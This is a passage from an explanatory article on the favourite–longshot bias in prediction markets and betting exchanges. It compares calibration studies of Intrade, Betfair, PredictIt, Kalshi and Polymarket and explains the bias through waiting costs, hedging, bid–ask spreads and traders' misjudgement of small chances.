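A No contract costs 1 − P and pays 1 − b on average. The trader buys it only if 1 − b is more than (1 − P)(1 + r), which means

P > (b + r)/(1 + r).

The trader does nothing when the price is between these two limits. If the trader believes the probability is 5% and requires a 5% return over one year, the limits are 4.8 and 9.5 cents. At 9 cents, the trader thinks the price is almost twice what it should be, but a No contract would return only 4.4% on average.

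The gap between the limits is equally wide for every belief, but its position relative to the belief changes. Nearly all of it lies above 5 cents for a belief of 5%, while for a belief of 95% it runs from 90.5 to 95.2 cents, almost all of it below 95. Waiting therefore lets prices stay too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones.

The gap also shrinks quickly as the event gets closer:

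| Time until payment | A trader who believes 5% buys Yes below | and buys No above |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 5.00 cents | 5.01 cents |
| One week | 5.00 cents | 5.09 cents |
| One month | 4.98 cents | 5.39 cents |
| Three months | 4.94 cents | 6.15 cents |
| One year | 4.76 cents | 9.52 cents |
| Four years | 4.11 cents | 21.84 cents |

A contract stays overpriced only if someone is willing to buy it at that price. Suppose one enthusiast thinks a $1 contract has a 20% chance of paying out, and everyone else thinks it has a 5% chance. With a year to go, the enthusiast would pay up to 19 cents, but the others would compete to sell until the price fell to about 9.5 cents. With a week to go, they would keep selling until it fell almost to 5 cents.

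Returns available elsewhere affect the price less when beliefs are more varied, because some people always disagree with the price enough to trade. In the five-trader example with equal wealth and free stakes, a 5% return elsewhere raises the price only from 25 cents to 25.8 cents.

Page and Clemen built the same cost into Manski's model. At a price of 20 cents and a return of 10%, everyone who puts the probability between 12% and 22% stays out. That range extends 8 points below the price but only 2 points above it, so the market may lose more sellers than buyers, which would raise the price.

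A small cost of waiting raises the price only if beliefs slightly below the price are also more common than beliefs slightly above it. With equal budgets, each missing Yes buyer would have bought four times as many contracts as each missing No buyer, which exactly offsets the wider range of beliefs that keeps No buyers out (8 points, against 2 for Yes buyers). Beliefs slightly below the price are normally more common for a longshot, since most traders think its chance is lower than the price. Page and Clemen also simulated markets with 10,000 traders, and the price moved towards 50 cents whether the traders were risk-neutral or had logarithmic utility.

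The model assumes that traders hold their contracts until the event. Someone who expects the price to fall from 9 cents to 6 within a month can buy No at 91 cents now, sell it at 94 after the fall, and earn 3 cents without waiting a year. This works only if other traders push the price down in the meantime, and they face the same cost of waiting.

### What happened on Intrade

Page and Clemen tested the prediction on 512,612 trades in 1,787 Intrade markets. Most of the markets were on sport, and 302 were on politics. They chose markets that lasted about a month or longer, and these lasted 205 days on average. For each price, they estimated how often the event happened.

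Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4%. The error was larger in politics, where these contracts paid out 10.9% and 92.8% of the time. Page and Clemen had no firm explanation for the difference but suggested that more people might be trying to manipulate political prices.

Many of these markets were linked. Bush's re-election and his result in Florida, for example, were hardly separate tests of the market. Page and Clemen therefore treated linked markets as one group when they calculated the uncertainty. They also sampled ten trades from each of the 597 groups so that a few busy markets would not dominate.

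To test the effect of time, the study grouped trades by whether they were made one day before the market ended, up to ten days before, 11 to 100 days before, or more than 100 days before. Prices were reasonably well calibrated near the end. The bias was strongest with more than 100 days to go. It was stronger further from the end in both political and non-political markets, although the estimates for these smaller groups were less precise. In a separate statistical model, the bias also grew with the time left. The amount of trading made no significant difference.

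This fits the theory, but the bias looks too large for ordinary interest to explain. Someone who bought No contracts at 80 cents would have collected 84.7 cents on average, a gain of 5.9%. An account paying 5% a year would have earned 2.8% over 205 days. In politics the gain was 11.4% and the average market lasted 257 days, so even a trader who held for that long would have earned about 17% a year before fees.

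Page and Clemen made this comparison stricter by estimating the bias from markets that opened before mid-January 2005 and trying to profit from it in later ones. Buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below that returned 9.55% on average. The profit disappeared only for a trader who discounted future money at 25% a year.

Some traders may have needed a return that high. A successful trader who makes 2% on each short-term bet can earn about 10% in five bets, so tying up money in a long-term contract costs that trader much more than lost bank interest. This would also explain why the bias persisted even though Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000. Alternatively, many traders may have enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. Page and Clemen found trades at prices that made no financial sense, such as above 95 cents with a year or more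 to go, when a savings account at 5% would have paid more than the contract could.

Time to the event is also hard to separate from information, because traders usually know more as the event approaches. Maresca avoided this problem in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) by simulating markets in which language models traded. The models received the same information whether the market lasted four days or two years, and Maresca knew the true probability. The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of bias. Language models may trade more rationally than people, so this is weak evidence about the size of the bias on a real platform, but it suggests that waiting caused only part of what Page and Clemen measured.

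### What interest on positions changes

Interest on the contract reduces the cost of waiting. If the platform pays i and the trader could earn r elsewhere, the limits above hold approximately with r − i in place of r. For example, if Kalshi pays 3.5% and the trader could earn 5% elsewhere, a trader who thinks the event has a 5% chance would buy No when Yes is priced above about 6.4 cents, compared with 9.5 cents if Kalshi paid no interest.

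In Maresca's simulations, paying interest restored about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait. Traders put 62% of their wealth into the market, compared with 17% without it, which was close to the 75% they put into the four-day market. Maresca thinks interest helps mainly by bringing traders in.

Interest on a contract is worth less than interest on a deposit because it depends on the contract's current value. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents spends $500 but earns interest on only $250 if the price falls to 25 cents. A trader who would otherwise buy shares may also want more than a savings rate. Antweiler therefore proposes, in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, that the operator invest customers' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that reflect each trader's attitude to risk.

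### Hedging can move the price away from every belief

In the examples with a single Yes-or-No contract, the price lay between the lowest and highest belief. Hedging can push it outside that range. Suppose every trader has $100,000, believes a recession has a 30% chance, and would lose $20,000 if one happened. At 30 cents, all of them would want to buy Yes as insurance and nobody would want to sell, so the price would rise above 30 cents.

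He and Treich give the resulting price for traders with logarithmic utility. If each has wealth w and belief b, and the event adds g to their wealth (a negative number if they lose), then

P = wb/(w + g(1 − b)).

In this example, the price is 30,000/86,000, or 34.9 cents, even though every trader believes the probability of a recession is 30%. If each trader instead stood to gain $20,000 from a recession, the price would be 26.3 cents.

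Hedging doesn't distort the price if the gains and losses cancel out. An election might cost oil companies as much as it earns makers of solar panels, and their purchases of Yes and No would then roughly balance. Traders with nothing at stake in the event also limit the distortion, since they can sell the overpriced contract if they have enough money and are willing to take the risk. Hedging is therefore most likely to distort the price when an event would hurt almost everyone, as a recession or a war would. The price is then probably somewhat too high, by an amount that depends on how many people use the market as insurance.

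### Betting exchanges and short contracts

The cost of waiting matters much less on a betting exchange, where most events are over within days. In the table above, the effect on a 5% outsider in a football match a week away is less than a tenth of a cent, which is smaller than the effect of Betfair's commission. Hedging should also matter less, because few people's income depends on who wins a match. A bookmaker that has taken too many bets on one team may hedge on an exchange, but other customers have an incentive to take the other side if the odds become too generous.

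How a price relates to traders' beliefs also depends on how much they stake. Whelan's model of Betfair assumes that every back bet is the same size. It does not use logarithmic utility, under which bettors stake a growing share of their wealth as they become more confident, because the small average bet on Betfair suggests that most customers do not bet this way. If equal stakes are a good description of Betfair, its odds should be closer to the median belief than to the average, except where professionals bet large sums.

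Prediction markets can settle just as quickly. In the Kalshi data of Bürgi and colleagues, about 70% of the contracts had prices only from the day the market closed and, at most, the day before. Many were on matters such as the next day's temperature. Having money tied up for so short a time can hardly explain a bias in their prices. But a Betfair market on an election two years away ties up a layer's money for as long as a prediction market would, so its price on an outsider needs the same caution.

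## How large the favourite–longshot bias is on each kind of market

Waiting costs, hedging and unequal stakes could all push prices away from the true chances, but only comparing past prices with results shows how far off prices have been, and the findings differ a lot between platforms. In a study of 200,622 football matches on Betfair, the odds just before kick-off were accurate on average. In a study of 46,282 Kalshi contracts, buyers of those costing less than 10 cents lost more than 60% on average. Some of the difference between platforms is real, and some comes from which events the researchers studied and how they counted.

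### Two tests for the bias

The simpler test groups past contracts by price and counts how many in each group paid out. If 1,000 contracts traded at 5 cents and 30 of them won, the win rate was 3% and the price was 2 cents too high. Luck can also produce a gap, especially when there are few events. If 1,000 unrelated events each have a 5% chance, the number that happen typically varies by about 7 either side of 50, so 30 would be strong evidence of bias. With 100 events, the number typically varies by about 2 either side of 5, so 3 could easily be luck.

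The other test uses all the prices at once. Researchers take the forecast error, which is the payout minus the price, and fit a straight line to it:

Y − P = α + ψP + random error

Here P is the price, and Y is $1 if the event happened and $0 if it didn't. If prices are right on average at every level, the constant α and the slope ψ are both zero. The favourite–longshot bias makes α negative and ψ positive, because cheap contracts pay less on average than they cost and expensive ones pay more. A positive α and a negative ψ indicate the reverse bias, in which longshots are too cheap.

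Bürgi and colleagues fitted this line to 156,986 prices of Yes contracts on Kalshi. With prices in cents, α was −1.736 and ψ was 0.034. At a price of 5 cents, the average error was −1.736 + 0.034 × 5, or about −1.6 cents, so these events happened about 3.4% of the time. At 95 cents, the average error was +1.5 cents, so the events happened about 96.5% of the time. The line crosses zero at 51 cents.

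They left the No contracts out of this test because each No price is $1 minus a Yes price, so including them would have doubled the sample without adding information. They also allowed for links between prices, because if one Oscar nominee wins, the others lose, and a contract recorded on ten days still has only one result.

### Why a small error costs buyers of longshots so much

Suppose a contract costs 2 cents more than its expected payout. The buyer loses an average of 4% at a price of 50 cents, 10% at 20 cents and 40% at 5 cents. The trader on the other side of the 5-cent contract pays 95 cents for No and gains 2 cents on average, a return of only 2.1%.

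The average of −40% and +2.1% is about −19%, even though the two traders together have lost nothing. This explains the average return of about −20% before fees in the Kalshi study, which counts every contract equally, whatever its price. The figure doesn't mean that Kalshi's customers lost a fifth of their money, because before fees they only passed money to each other.

### Betting exchanges before the event starts

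The earliest of these studies, *Market Efficiency in Person‐to‐Person Betting* (Smith, Paton and Vaughan Williams, 2006), compared Betfair with bookmakers on 799 British horse races and reported "significantly lower" biases on the exchange. Whelan describes the result more strongly, saying the study found a favourite–longshot bias in bookmakers' odds but none in the average odds on Betfair.

Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2022), in *Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets*, found the opposite of the favourite–longshot bias. Outsiders won more often than their Betfair odds implied, and favourites won less often. The data covered 1,004 of the 1,900 English Premier League matches played between August 2009 and May 2014. The slope was −0.26 for home wins and −0.25 for away wins.

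Whelan calls these odds "slightly biased", but slopes of that size are very large. The same test on Whelan's own 200,622 matches from 2022 to 2024 gave a slope of −0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the odds were perfectly unbiased, chance alone would produce a result at least this far from zero about 21% of the time. The fitted lines imply the following win rates:

| Sample | Events priced at 10% happened | Events priced at 70% happened |
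|---|---|---|
| Betfair football, all results (Whelan) | 10.2% | 69.9% |
| Betfair Premier League, home wins (Angelini and colleagues) | 16.8% | 61.2% |
| Betfair Premier League, away wins (Angelini and colleagues) | 13.5% | 58.3% |
| Kalshi, Yes contracts (Bürgi and colleagues) | 8.6% | 70.6% |

Angelini and colleagues also tested whether bettors could have profited from the bias. Before commission, backing every home team at odds above 4.16 would have made a 40% profit, with 38 winners from 183 bets, and backing every away team at odds above 7.14 would have made 56%, with 28 winners from 195. About ten fewer winners in either group would have wiped out that group's profit, and the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same matches on which they calculated the profits.

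They then tested the rule on the 2019/20 season, which they had not used to choose it. It picked 175 bets, of which 31 won, for a return of 52%. This result is harder to dismiss, although it still depends on only 31 upsets.

Whelan suggests that the Premier League sample was too small or unrepresentative. Whelan's larger study rules out a bias of this size in Betfair's football odds generally, but not in the Premier League, which plays only 380 matches a season and so made up about half a percent of the study's sample. I would treat Betfair's odds before kick-off as unbiased, with some doubt about that one league.

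Even the large study provides little evidence about extreme longshots. Before kick-off, few teams have more than a 90% chance of winning, so few match outcomes are as unlikely as the events covered by the cheapest contracts on Kalshi.

### Political markets at Iowa and PredictIt

The Iowa markets also seem free of the bias. In *Longshots, overconfidence and efficiency on the Iowa Electronic Market*, Berg and Rietz (2019) tested for it and for its opposite, which would arise if overconfident traders pushed prices too close to 0 or 100%. They found no longshot bias. They also found no sign of overconfidence when the event was near, though it may have distorted prices somewhat when the event was a moderate time away.

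PredictIt's prices showed a favourite–longshot bias. Restocchi, McGroarty and Gerding, in *The Temporal Evolution of Mispricing in Prediction Markets*, used closing prices from all 3,363 of its markets between October 2014 and November 2016. For each day before the end of a market, they sorted the prices into bands 2 to 10 cents wide and compared the price in each band with the share of contracts that paid out. They added up the errors, counting overpriced longshots and underpriced favourites as positive. A total above zero indicates a favourite–longshot bias, but because it is summed across bands, a total of 0.025 doesn't mean that a typical price was 2.5 cents out.

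| Length of the market | Number of markets | Average bias | Bias on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 days | 1,784 | 0.038 | 0.058 |
| 10 to 25 days | 600 | 0.068 | 0.089 |
| 25 to 50 days | 435 | 0.039 | 0.136 |
| More than 50 days | 544 | 0.008 | 0.151 |
| All | 3,363 | 0.025 | 0.061 |

The longest PredictIt markets had almost no bias on average but the most on their last day. This contradicts Page and Clemen, who found prices well calibrated near a market's end and biased earlier. But the last-day figure for the longest markets comes from only 544 prices, split between many bands, so a few surprising results could change it a lot. The researchers also treated each day's figure as separate evidence when they tested significance, although the prices came from the same markets each day. The evidence that PredictIt prices are biased is therefore stronger than the evidence about when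 the bias occurs.

### Kalshi

The Kalshi data run from the market's opening in 2021 to April 2025. Bürgi and colleagues took the last trade in each contract and, where possible, the last trade 24 hours earlier, 48 hours earlier and so on, up to ten days before closing. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading and markets open for less than a day. Counting both sides of each trade gave 313,972 prices.

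Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60% on average, including takers' fees. The losses shrank as the price rose, and contracts above 50 cents made small gains. The fitted line implies a loss of about 31% at 5 cents but more than 80% at 2 cents, so the cheapest contracts raise the average loss for the group costing 10 cents or less.

The bias appeared in every category of event, but its form varied. The win rates below come from the line fitted to each category.

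| Category | Slope | Yes at 5 cents won | Yes at 95 cents won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | 0.058 | 3.3% | 98.6% |
| Other | 0.053 | 2.9% | 97.6% |
| Economics | 0.034 | 4.2% | 97.3% |
| Financials | 0.032 | 3.7% | 96.6% |
| Climate and weather | 0.031 | 4.2% | 96.9% |
| Politics | 0.022 | 3.2% | 95.2% |
| Entertainment | 0.020 | 2.3% | 94.1% |
| All | 0.034 | 3.4% | 96.5% |

In politics and entertainment, the slope was not clearly different from zero. Yes contracts were overpriced at nearly every price level. Cheap ones were overpriced as in other categories, but expensive ones were priced about right or even too high, whereas the favourite–longshot bias would make them too cheap.

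The same thing happened across all markets where only one of several outcomes could win. The slope was only 0.017 and the constant −1.756, so Yes was overpriced by 1.7 cents at 5 cents and still by 0.1 cents at 95. This would happen if the last traded prices of rival outcomes usually added up to more than 100%, and rescaling them would then remove part of the error. For markets with a single Yes-or-No contract, the slope was much steeper, at 0.045, and Yes contracts priced at 95 cents won 98.7% of the time.

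The bias was only slightly smaller in contracts that traded more. When Bürgi and colleagues divided the closing prices into five groups by trading volume, the slope fell from 0.045 in the least traded group to 0.032 in the most traded, with most of the drop between the lowest group and the middle one. When they grouped contracts by average trade size, the slope was steepest where trades were largest, so people who bet more at a time were evidently no better at avoiding the bias.

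It is too early to say that the bias is disappearing. The slope fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first months of 2025, and Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence of a decline. But the slope was almost as low in 2022, at 0.023, before rising again.

### Polymarket

Polymarket has far more data, but the measured bias depends on how one averages the data. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 561 million purchases made between November 2022 and March 2026 in markets that had since settled. They calculated what each purchase would have returned, before fees, if the buyer had held it until the market settled.

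| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | 95% range | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every market | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Every event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

An event here is a group of related markets. The 2024 presidential election was one event, with a separate market for each candidate. Suppose longshots return +10% in an event with one market and −10% in an event with nine. The average return is −8% over the ten markets but zero over the two events. On Polymarket, longshots tended to return less in events with many markets and in events where people spent the most money on longshots.

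The average over markets is the most natural guide for someone with the price of a single contract, though a contract from a long list of candidates has probably done worse than that average. The average over dollars is a better measure of how much buyers lost, but it is very imprecise because a few popular events can dominate it.

Averaged over markets, contracts below 10 cents lost 6.3%, yet they paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Both can be true. Suppose half the contracts cost 1 cent and win 0.5% of the time, while the other half cost 8 cents and win 9% of the time. The prices are too low by 0.25 points on average, but the returns are −50% and +12.5%, which average about −19%. A negative average return on longshots therefore doesn't show that every cheap price is too high.

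The results also differ by subject:

| Category | Below 10 cents, every market equal | Below 10 cents, every dollar equal | 90 cents or more, every market equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | +0.64% |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | +1.04% |
| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8% | +0.74% |
| Tech | −20.7% | −18.9% | +0.82% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% | +0.50% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% | +0.09% |
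| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% | −0.23% |

Only crypto and politics show the bias clearly on both measures. Sports shows no sign of it, although the average over dollars is too imprecise there to be of much use, with a range from −75% to +111%. In weather, the two averages have opposite signs. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that a single question about tomorrow's highest temperature has both cheap contracts on extreme values and expensive ones on likely values, and that pooling them can hide errors in opposite directions.

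Heavy trading did not remove the bias on Polymarket either. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe divided longshot purchases into four groups by the market's trading volume up to that point. Buyers lost between 4% and 7% in the first three groups and 29% in the group with the most trading. Longshot buyers also lost slightly more in events where traders could net their collateral across rival outcomes (7.8%) than in other events (5.9%), although netting makes it cheaper to bet against longshots. Because these were different events, the comparison doesn't show that netting made prices worse, but it does suggest that netting alone is not enough to correct them.

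Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, weighted every trade equally and found a much smaller error on Polymarket than on Kalshi. Contracts priced below 10 cents cost 5.2 cents on average and paid 0.23 cents less, a loss of about 4%. At 5.2 cents, the line fitted to Kalshi's data gives an error of about 1.6 cents. The largest error on Polymarket was among favourites priced between 80 and 90 cents, which paid almost a cent more than they cost.

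Polymarket seems to have less bias than Kalshi, but the headline figures of 6% and 60% exaggerate the difference. More than half of the settled Polymarket markets were on sport, where there was no bias, while Kalshi only began to offer sport near the end of the period studied. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also weighted purchases within each market by the money spent, so a contract bought for 1 cent counted for less than one bought for 9 cents. Bürgi and colleagues counted the two equally.

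### What makers and takers earned

A taker who pays 4 cents for a contract worth 3 loses 25%, even if the midpoint between the bid and the ask is exactly 3 cents. The bid–ask spread alone can therefore make longshots look overpriced. One can test for this by looking at makers who buy longshots. They should break even or profit if takers lose only because of the spread, but they should lose as well if the price itself is too high.

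On Betfair, the spread and the commission seem to explain all of the favourite–longshot bias before kick-off. Whelan identified the maker and the taker in about 900,000 bets on the results of 152,102 matches by comparing each trade with the offers on screen just before it. Takers lost 2.5% on average after commission, and lost most on longshots. Makers gained 0.6%, and their returns were close to zero at almost every probability.

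The average of the two figures is a loss of about 1%, which is what a 2% commission on winnings would produce if the odds were unbiased. (If p is the probability that the backer wins, the backer pays on average about 2% × (1 − p) of the money at risk and the layer about 2% × p, so the average of the two is 1% for any p.) The comparable loss on Kalshi was about 20%. Much of the difference arises because two-thirds of the Kalshi prices were near 0 or $1, where small errors cause large percentage losses.

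| Market and bets | Makers | Takers |
|---|---|---|
| Betfair, match results | +0.6% | −2.5% |
| Betfair, total goals | +2.0% | −2.2% |
| Kalshi, all contracts | −9.6% | −31.5% |
| Polymarket, below 10 cents, every market equal | −3.5% | −31.2% |
| Polymarket, below 10 cents, every dollar equal | −17.6% | −22.2% |
| Polymarket, 90 cents or more, every market equal | +0.6% | −0.5% |

(The Betfair and Kalshi returns are after fees, and the Polymarket returns are before fees.)

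Kalshi's makers also lost money on cheap contracts, so the spread can't explain all of the bias there. They did better than takers partly because they bought only 43.5% of the contracts costing 10 cents or less but 56.5% of those costing 90 cents or more. They earned 2.6% on contracts costing 50 cents or more.

With every market weighted equally, makers on Polymarket lost 3.5% on longshots and takers lost 31%. Much of the takers' loss evidently came from accepting the asking price. If a taker bought the longshot in the last trade, that price, used as a forecast, is therefore likely to overstate the true chance by more than the bid–ask midpoint does.

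### The last minutes and the last day

The odds were accurate before kick-off but became much less accurate towards the end of a match. Whelan repeated the calculation at six points during play. After 15 minutes, the returns looked much as they had before kick-off. By 105 minutes after kick-off, or about the 87th minute of play excluding half-time and added time, takers lost about 70% on the least likely tenth of their bets. Makers who backed longshots lost almost as much, so the spread was not the cause.

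At long odds, a 70% loss can come from a small error in probability. Odds of 50 imply a 2% chance of winning, so if teams at those odds win 0.6% of the time, their backers lose 70% of their stakes. Takers who backed strong favourites in the second half made small profits, even after commission.

Intrade's sports contracts had shown the same pattern years earlier. Page (2012), in *'It ain't over till it's over'*, found that their prices had only minor bias for most of each contract's life but were much less well calibrated in the final moments, when traders overestimated the losing team's chance of a comeback. Page named this the "Yogi Berra bias", after the baseball player credited with the title phrase. According to Whelan's summary, the study covered 1,100 markets on American sport, and the large losses on longshots appeared in the last 15 minutes.

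Angelini and colleagues' study of the first goal in a match fits this too. When an outsider scored first, especially late in the game, the odds on it winning were too generous. Betting on the scoring team 20 seconds after the goal, whenever it was underpriced according to their model, would have returned 35% for home teams and 70% for away teams before commission. Bets placed five minutes after the goal would have returned 12% and 25%. The odds on the conceding team were not clearly wrong, so the draw was probably overpriced, and bettors seem to have expected too many equalisers.

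But they found that an early goal by a strong favourite made bettors too confident in that team, so a tendency to expect comebacks after every goal doesn't fully explain the late bias.

On Kalshi, too, cheap contracts did worst on the closing day, when makers lost about as much on them as takers did. Bürgi and colleagues suggest this may be a version of the same effect. Many of the contracts they studied were on temperatures or economic figures rather than games, so excitement at a close finish doesn't obviously explain all of it.

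### The evidence side by side

All the exchange studies cover horse racing or football, while most of the older evidence from prediction markets comes from politics. The difference in bias between Betfair and PredictIt could therefore be due to the difference between sport and elections. No study in the table tests Betfair's odds on elections, but Polymarket lists both subjects and so allows a partial check. Its prices showed a clear bias in politics and none in sport. A contract's subject is therefore at least as good a guide to its likely bias as the kind of platform it trades on.

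| Market and study | Events | Time to settlement | Sample | Favourite–longshot bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betfair (Smith and colleagues) | British horse racing | Before the race | 799 races | None or little, and less than at bookmakers |
| Betfair (Angelini and colleagues) | Premier League football | At kick-off | 1,004 matches | Large reverse bias |
| Betfair (Whelan) | Football | At kick-off | 200,622 matches | None found |
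| Betfair (Whelan) | Football | Last few minutes | Matches from 2022 to 2024 | Takers lose about 70% on the least likely outcomes |
| Iowa (Berg and Rietz) | Yes-or-no questions such as who wins an election | Short and intermediate | Iowa's binary markets | None found |
| Intrade (Page) | American sport | Last 15 minutes | About 1,100 markets | Large, but minor earlier on |
| PredictIt (Restocchi and colleagues) | Politics | Up to 50 days | 3,363 markets | Small on average, larger on the last day |
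| Kalshi (Bürgi and colleagues) | Many subjects | Up to 10 days | 313,972 prices | Contracts of 10 cents or less lose over 60% |
| Polymarket (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe) | Many subjects | Any | 561 million purchases | Contracts below 10 cents lose 6.3% in the average market, but not in sport |
| Polymarket (Qin and Yang) | Many subjects | Any | About 238 million trades | Contracts averaging 5.2 cents are 0.23 cents too expensive |

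## Why the bias differs, and how to correct a price for it

Takers lose heavily on longshots on Betfair, Kalshi and Polymarket, partly because they pay the spread to trade immediately.

### How disagreement costs the buyers of longshots

In Whelan's model of Betfair, customers disagree about an outcome's chance but are right on average, and each picks whichever choice looks most profitable. Suppose, in contract terms, that a taker can buy Yes at 11 cents, a maker can bid 9 cents, and three in four bids find a seller. Someone who puts the chance at 14% expects to make 3 cents by buying at once and 3.75 cents by bidding (three-quarters of 5 cents), so they bid. Someone who puts it at 20% expects 9 cents from buying and 8.25 cents from bidding, so they buy. Customers switch from bidding to buying at 17%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% can post offers on both sides and hope to earn the gap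 between the two prices, or stay out if the commission would use it up.

The takers are therefore the people whose opinions are furthest from the average, which in this model makes them the most mistaken. If they pay 11 cents for a 10% chance of winning $1, they lose about 9% of their money on average (10/11 − 1). The makers pay 89 cents for the other side, which wins 90% of the time, and gain about 1%. On a favourite with a 90% chance that costs 91 cents, the takers lose about 1% and the makers, who pay 9 cents for a 10% chance, gain about 11%. Whelan assumes that opinions vary by the same number of percentage points whatever the true chance, so the gap between the takers' price and the true chance stays about the same, and takers lose the largest share of their stake on longshots.

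The gap also depends on how easily makers find takers, and so on how busy the venue is. Whelan's preferred assumption is that 90% of customers estimate the probability to within 5 percentage points. In a contract version of the model without fees, takers would then pay about 10.3 cents for an outcome with a 10% chance if three-quarters of posted offers were accepted, and 10.6 cents if 60% were. Their average loss would rise from 3% to almost 6% with the same spread of opinion. Using the midpoint removes this part of the bias.

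The model fits Betfair's pre-match betting well, where takers lose more as their chance of winning falls and makers roughly break even. It also predicts that makers profit most when takers bet on near-certainties. Few match results are that certain, but many bets on total goals are, and makers' returns on those bets did jump once the taker's chance of winning passed 90%. Whelan chose the spread of opinion to fit the returns, so the pattern of losses is better evidence for the model than their size. The model also assumes that the average opinion is right, without explaining why.

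### Why Kalshi also needs overstated small chances

On Kalshi, makers who bought longshots lost money too. If opinions were right on average, they should have made their largest percentage profits there. Bürgi and colleagues therefore let the average opinion lean towards 50%:

average belief = π + β(0.5 − π)

Here π is the true chance and β is the strength of the error. The versions that best matched Kalshi's returns had β between 0.06 and 0.12. With β at 0.09, the average trader puts a 2% chance at 6.3%, a 5% chance at 9% and a 95% chance at 91%. Traders also have to disagree more than three times as widely as in the Betfair model.

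This error nearly doubles a 5% chance, though Bürgi and colleagues call it modest. The formula also looks wrong at the extreme, because it implies that traders on average give even an impossible event a 4.5% chance, while some Kalshi contracts trade at 1 cent. Traders who judged the chances correctly but enjoyed cheap bets with large payouts could produce similar returns. The evidence for excess demand for longshots is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of it.

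Makers might instead lose because their bids go out of date. When bad news arrives, someone can sell to a maker who has not yet cancelled an old bid, and the maker's loss would normally show within minutes. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for this on Polymarket by following longshots that makers had bought. Valued at later trading prices, the contracts had gained 4.9% after five minutes, 7.0% after an hour and 6.6% after a day, but they had lost 36% by settlement. The later prices may include asking prices that the makers could not have sold at, so the test doesn't rule out some outdated bids, but the contracts evidently stayed overpriced for at least a day.

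Habitual longshot buyers don't explain the losses either. The 10% of Polymarket accounts with the strongest past preference for longshots made 26.6% of the following month's longshot purchases by value. They lost 22.0% on those purchases, while everyone else lost 20.3% on theirs.

Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found a different error in Kalshi contracts about a named person or company. Yes was too expensive at every price level. Overstating small chances can't explain this, because it would make a 70-cent Yes too cheap. These traders seem to prefer betting that something *will* happen. Rothschild and Pennock thought that people prefer buying to selling, but that wouldn't favor Yes on Kalshi, where both sides buy a contract.

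The error was large enough for makers to earn 1.91 cents per contract in these markets, more than twice what they earned on contracts about share indexes, asset prices and the economy. They did so even though some takers had inside information. In February 2026, members of Jeff Bezos's stepson's fraternity bought No on whether Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos did not attend.

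### How much the trading rules explain

The trades each platform allows explain less of the difference in bias between Betfair and Kalshi than one might expect. Customers can bet against a longshot on either platform for the same money up front, and most of the Kalshi contracts studied were too close to settlement for the cost of waiting to matter much.

On Polymarket, bets on longshots did no better where traders could net rival outcomes. They also lost 5.2% in the average market without trading fees. In markets with fees, they lost more in the average market (13.0%) but did better when every dollar counted equally (a 10.0% gain). These comparisons involve different events, so they are weak evidence on any one rule, but they give little support to the idea that collateral or fees cause the bias.

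Professional trading is a more promising explanation. According to Whelan, automated programs do a huge amount of the trading on Betfair. Bartlett and O'Hara report that, during the period they studied, large share-trading firms such as Citadel Securities stayed away from Kalshi, partly because the firms had no way to hedge the contracts. Kalshi estimated that big institutions accounted for only about 5% of matched bids.

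Bürgi and colleagues suggest three reasons why traders had not eliminated the bias. The sums were small, with a median of $8,982 staked on each contract. Traders may not have known about the bias. The profits were also risky. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned an average return of 2.6%, with a standard deviation of 33%. Bürgi and colleagues cite Paul Samuelson's argument that someone who rejects one such gamble should also reject a series of them.

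That argument applies to someone who keeps adding bets of the same size. An investor can instead divide a fixed sum among 1,000 unrelated contracts, which would reduce the standard deviation to about 1%. The small amounts on offer therefore seem to explain the bias better than the risk does. They can't fully explain it, because the bias also appeared in the most heavily traded markets on Kalshi and Polymarket.

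Combination bets provide the best evidence that the form of trading matters. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that Kalshi bets combining several games cost systematically more than the product of the separate games' prices, although those prices were well calibrated at the time. One reason could be the lack of a public order book, if Kalshi prices combinations by private quote as Polymarket does. But combinations may also attract people who like long odds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trading rules.

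### Events, timing and customers

The rival explanation is that the platforms list different events, at different times, for different people. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found that Kalshi's sports prices were close to calibrated during the last two days of trading, while its political prices were far from calibrated, even though both kinds of contract trade under the same collateral rules and in the same type of order book. Le found the same difference on Polymarket.

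The bias also changes during a single event. Betfair's rules stay the same from kick-off to the final whistle, yet its longshots become badly overpriced near the end, as they did on Intrade, so the venue can't be the only cause. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* reports that Kalshi's prices on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but badly miscalibrated near its end. Whelan suggests that people judge probabilities badly when they are tense and have to decide quickly.

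The mix of customers could matter as much. In *It Takes All Sorts*, Restocchi, McGroarty and colleagues simulated a bookmaker facing five kinds of bettor: random, well informed, risk-averse, risk-loving and prone to misjudge small chances. Changing the proportions alone could produce a strong bias, a weak one or a reversed one. A bookmaker sets its own prices, so the result may not apply exactly to an exchange, but it shows that markets with identical rules can have different biases.

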